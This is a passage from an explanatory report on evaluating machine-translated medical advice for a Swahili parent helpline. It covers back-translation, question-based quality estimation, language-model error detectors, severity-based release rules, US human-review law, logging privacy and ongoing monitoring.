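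Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the 28 translations to carry a moderate to life-threatening risk. The quality-estimation tool rated two of these nine as consistent with the original and five as keeping most of the meaning, and it gave only two the lowest label. An operator who held back only translations with the lowest label would have sent the other seven to patients.

Physicians made better decisions about the dangerous translations when they saw a back-translation:

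| Instruction | Risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy medicines and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses and times | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
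| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality labels helped more with good translations, and the group that saw them did better overall on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. Back-translation may therefore have made the physicians more suspicious of every translation, good or bad. For dose instructions, that extra suspicion is worthwhile. But even with a back-translation, most of the physicians made the wrong decision about the medicines to avoid.

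Back-translation can hide an error. In "Give it at once", the lay phrase "at once" may become "mara moja" in Swahili and return as "at once", so the tester sees a perfect match, though a parent could read the Swahili as "give it one time". Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. "Noon" is correctly "saa sita mchana" in Swahili, but a literal translation back into English gives "six in the afternoon", and the tester may reject the message.

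Ki, Duh and Carpuat argue in *AskQE* that a good translator is unlikely to hide errors during back-translation, and that the worst result would be too much caution. The "mara moja" example suggests this is too optimistic, because even an excellent translator will choose the likelier meaning of an ambiguous phrase, which is often the one the English writer intended. Using a different translator for the back-translation may help with faults peculiar to one system, but probably not with ambiguity.

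#### Asking questions about the translation

AskQE replaces a general comparison with specific questions. A language model lists the facts in the English text and writes questions about them. It answers each question twice, once from the original English and once from the back-translation, and a program compares the answers. If the original has "four doses" and the back-translation has "more than four doses", the two answers about the limit should differ and reveal the error.

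The method clearly distinguished planted changes in meaning from planted spelling errors. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of answers match, translations with altered meanings averaged 0.50 and those with spelling errors averaged 0.82. The difference was much smaller for real translations of biomedical texts, which averaged 0.69 if they had critical errors and 0.74 if they had at most neutral errors.

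On the biomedical texts, AskQE's accept-or-reject decisions matched those of professional translators 75.75% of the time. A simple similarity score for the back-translation matched 68.85% of the time, and the best result from the two quality-estimation tools was 63.77%. A cruder version of AskQE, with a rejection threshold of five mismatched answers, reached 74.19%. The texts had only 3.4 questions on average, so that version must have accepted almost everything. This suggests that about three-quarters of the translations were acceptable, and that AskQE did little better than accepting them all would have.

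AskQE also had difficulty detecting changes of intensity, so it could fail to notice that a translation had dropped "probably". It used Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, and a newer one may do better. The helpline could also write its own fixed questions, such as "How many doses may the child have in a day, at most?" and "Does the answer say that the cause is certain?" A generated set might not include the second question.

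In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat tested whether such aids help people. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Half were safe, and each person decided first without help and then with one of four aids:

| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
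| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

The difference between the question table and back-translation could be due to chance. Participants were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The researchers chose examples on which bilingual judges largely agreed, so real translations would probably be harder to judge. Even with the best aid, people were wrong nearly a quarter of the time, which is too often for dose advice.

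#### Language models that look for critical errors

A more direct method is to give a language model the original and the translation and ask whether the translation contains a major error. Chopra and colleagues tested this in English and German. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a simple instruction, and the best result from any language model they tried:

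| Test set | GPT-4o | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| SynCED-EnDe 2025, which includes planted errors | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| WMT-22 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| WMT-21, which has subtler changes of meaning | 0.33 | 0.51 |

A checker can therefore look nearly perfect on one test and miss many errors on another. GPT-4o mini got the best results on the two WMT sets after training on about 170,000 labelled translations, some from the same collections. Few languages have that much training data. The helpline should test any checker on real Swahili errors before relying on it.

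When critical errors are rare, many of a checker's alarms will be false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 translated answers contain a critical error, and a checker catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will catch 80 bad translations, miss 20, and flag 495 good ones, so only about one alarm in seven will be real.

Checks also take time. In Al Sahili and colleagues' translation trial, the median time per item was 3.4 seconds with GPT-5.1 and 10.9 seconds with GPT-5-mini. AskQE needs several model calls besides the back-translation. The helpline could run quick checks for the right language, matching numbers and translator refusals on every answer, and run the slower checks only on answers about medicines or danger signs.

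### Release rules by severity

An operator should decide which failures will block a release before it sees the test results, when there is less temptation to excuse them. These limits would be a reasonable starting point for the helpline:

| Severity | Examples | Before release | If it happens in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could seriously harm the child | Reversed dose limit, lost danger sign | No failures in 300 independent pairs, and fixed wording or human review for every such message | Stop machine translation of that kind of message the same day |
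| Could mislead the parent | Lost "probably", refusal that sounds like consent | No failures in 100 independent pairs | Send similar answers to a reviewer until a fix passes the test |
| Awkward but clear | Stiff or overly formal wording | No fixed limit | Correct it in the next update |

For the first row, a test with no failures is not enough, because 300 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. The message templates described earlier avoid most of this risk, but the operator must still test how the system chooses a template and fills in the number.

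After fixing a failure, the tester should write new pairs of the same kind, because the old pair shows only whether the fix works on the sentence that prompted it.

### When the law requires a human reviewer

US rules require human review for some machine translations in health care. The rule is section 92.201 of title 45 of the federal regulations, which appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. It applies to "covered entities", which include hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal funding. In the version current on July 20, 2026, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

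- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A dose limit clearly falls under the second condition, and most discharge instructions would meet at least one. The rule makes no exception for translations that pass an automatic check. Reviewing a random sample would not be enough, because the duty applies to each translation that meets a condition. The review clause also has no exception for emergencies, which is a reason to use messages that a qualified translator has approved in advance.

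Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that the rule limits its definition of machine translation to automated, text-based translation. A speech-translation app may fall outside that definition, but where the rules require spoken interpretation, a covered entity must offer a qualified interpreter. It is unclear whether the review clause covers direct inference, which involves no translation. The risk to the patient is much the same, so a hospital would be unwise to use direct inference to avoid human review.

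In October 2025, a federal court struck down the gender-identity provisions of the 2024 regulation that contains this rule. In June 2026, the US health department, HHS, announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, on which language-access duties largely rest.

On July 23, HHS (2026) announced a rule ending "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, an older civil-rights law. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. The change could weaken some legal challenges to poor language services, but it amends the Title VI regulations, which are separate from section 92.201. US operators should check the current text before relying on it.

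A 2010 EU directive on criminal proceedings sets a more general standard. It requires translations good enough to safeguard a fair trial, but doesn't mention machine translation. The US rule would not normally bind a helpline in Kenya, but its three conditions are a sensible guide to which messages need a reviewer.

### Logging and its privacy cost

To trace an error, the helpline needs the parent's original message, its English translation, the model's answer and the Swahili version that the parent received. Without the original message, a reviewer can't tell whether the translation was wrong or the parent asked an odd question. The helpline also needs the version of each component, the results of the checks, and a record of refused or empty translations.

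These logs contain a family's health information in two languages, so removing names from only one version is not enough. Automated removal is also harder after translation. "Neema" is a common name that also means "grace", and a translator might turn it into an ordinary English word that a name filter would miss. The Swahili log would still identify the child.

The helpline could keep the full text of flagged exchanges and a random sample of the others, and delete the rest after a short period. For the deleted messages, it could keep only the check results, component versions and template numbers. However, if the helpline discovers a fault months later, it may not be able to find every parent who received the wrong advice. This risk may justify keeping the text of answers about doses for longer, with strict limits on who can read it.

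Outside translation and checking services add another privacy risk because each may receive the message. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) examines whether compact language models can detect critical translation errors on a user's own device. An operator could also run such a model on its own server to check messages without sending them to another company.

### Monitoring and retesting

A daily random sample can show whether quality is falling. Suppose a Swahili speaker reads 50 answers a day. If 1% contain a critical error, the reader has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one in a day and a 97% chance over a week. If the rate is 0.1%, the reader will take about 20 days on average to find the first error. The reader should therefore also check flagged answers but, as with benchmark checks, leave them out of the estimated error rate.

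An online translator may change without notice, so the helpline could run a small set of pairs every day and the full set whenever it knows a component has changed. This includes changes to the model and its instructions, since the translator may mistranslate a new phrase that the model starts using for "probably".

The tester should compare results pair by pair. If the old and new translators each fail five pairs out of 300, the new one may fail five different pairs, including a dose limit that the old one translated correctly. The tester should also keep some pairs private and change them regularly, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends for safety tests, so that developers can't tune the system to them.

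### Reports from users

Users need a way to report translation errors that doesn't depend on the same translator. Each answer could end with a fixed Swahili line, written by a native speaker, saying that a machine translated the answer and giving a short code to send if something seems wrong. The report should go straight to a Swahili speaker, along with the original message and all the translations. The line should also give an emergency number, so that nobody who needs urgent help waits for a reply to an error report.

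A low number of reports doesn't show that errors are rare, because a parent may report a nonsensical sentence but not a missing dose limit. The helpline could check for such omissions by asking some parents a fixed question in Swahili, such as "How many doses can you give today at most?" This resembles "teach-back", the practice mentioned earlier of having patients repeat their instructions, which Ki and colleagues suggest combining with automatic questions. The fixed question tests what the parent understood and needs no back-translation. If the answer is wrong, a nurse should call the parent before anyone investigates the translator.
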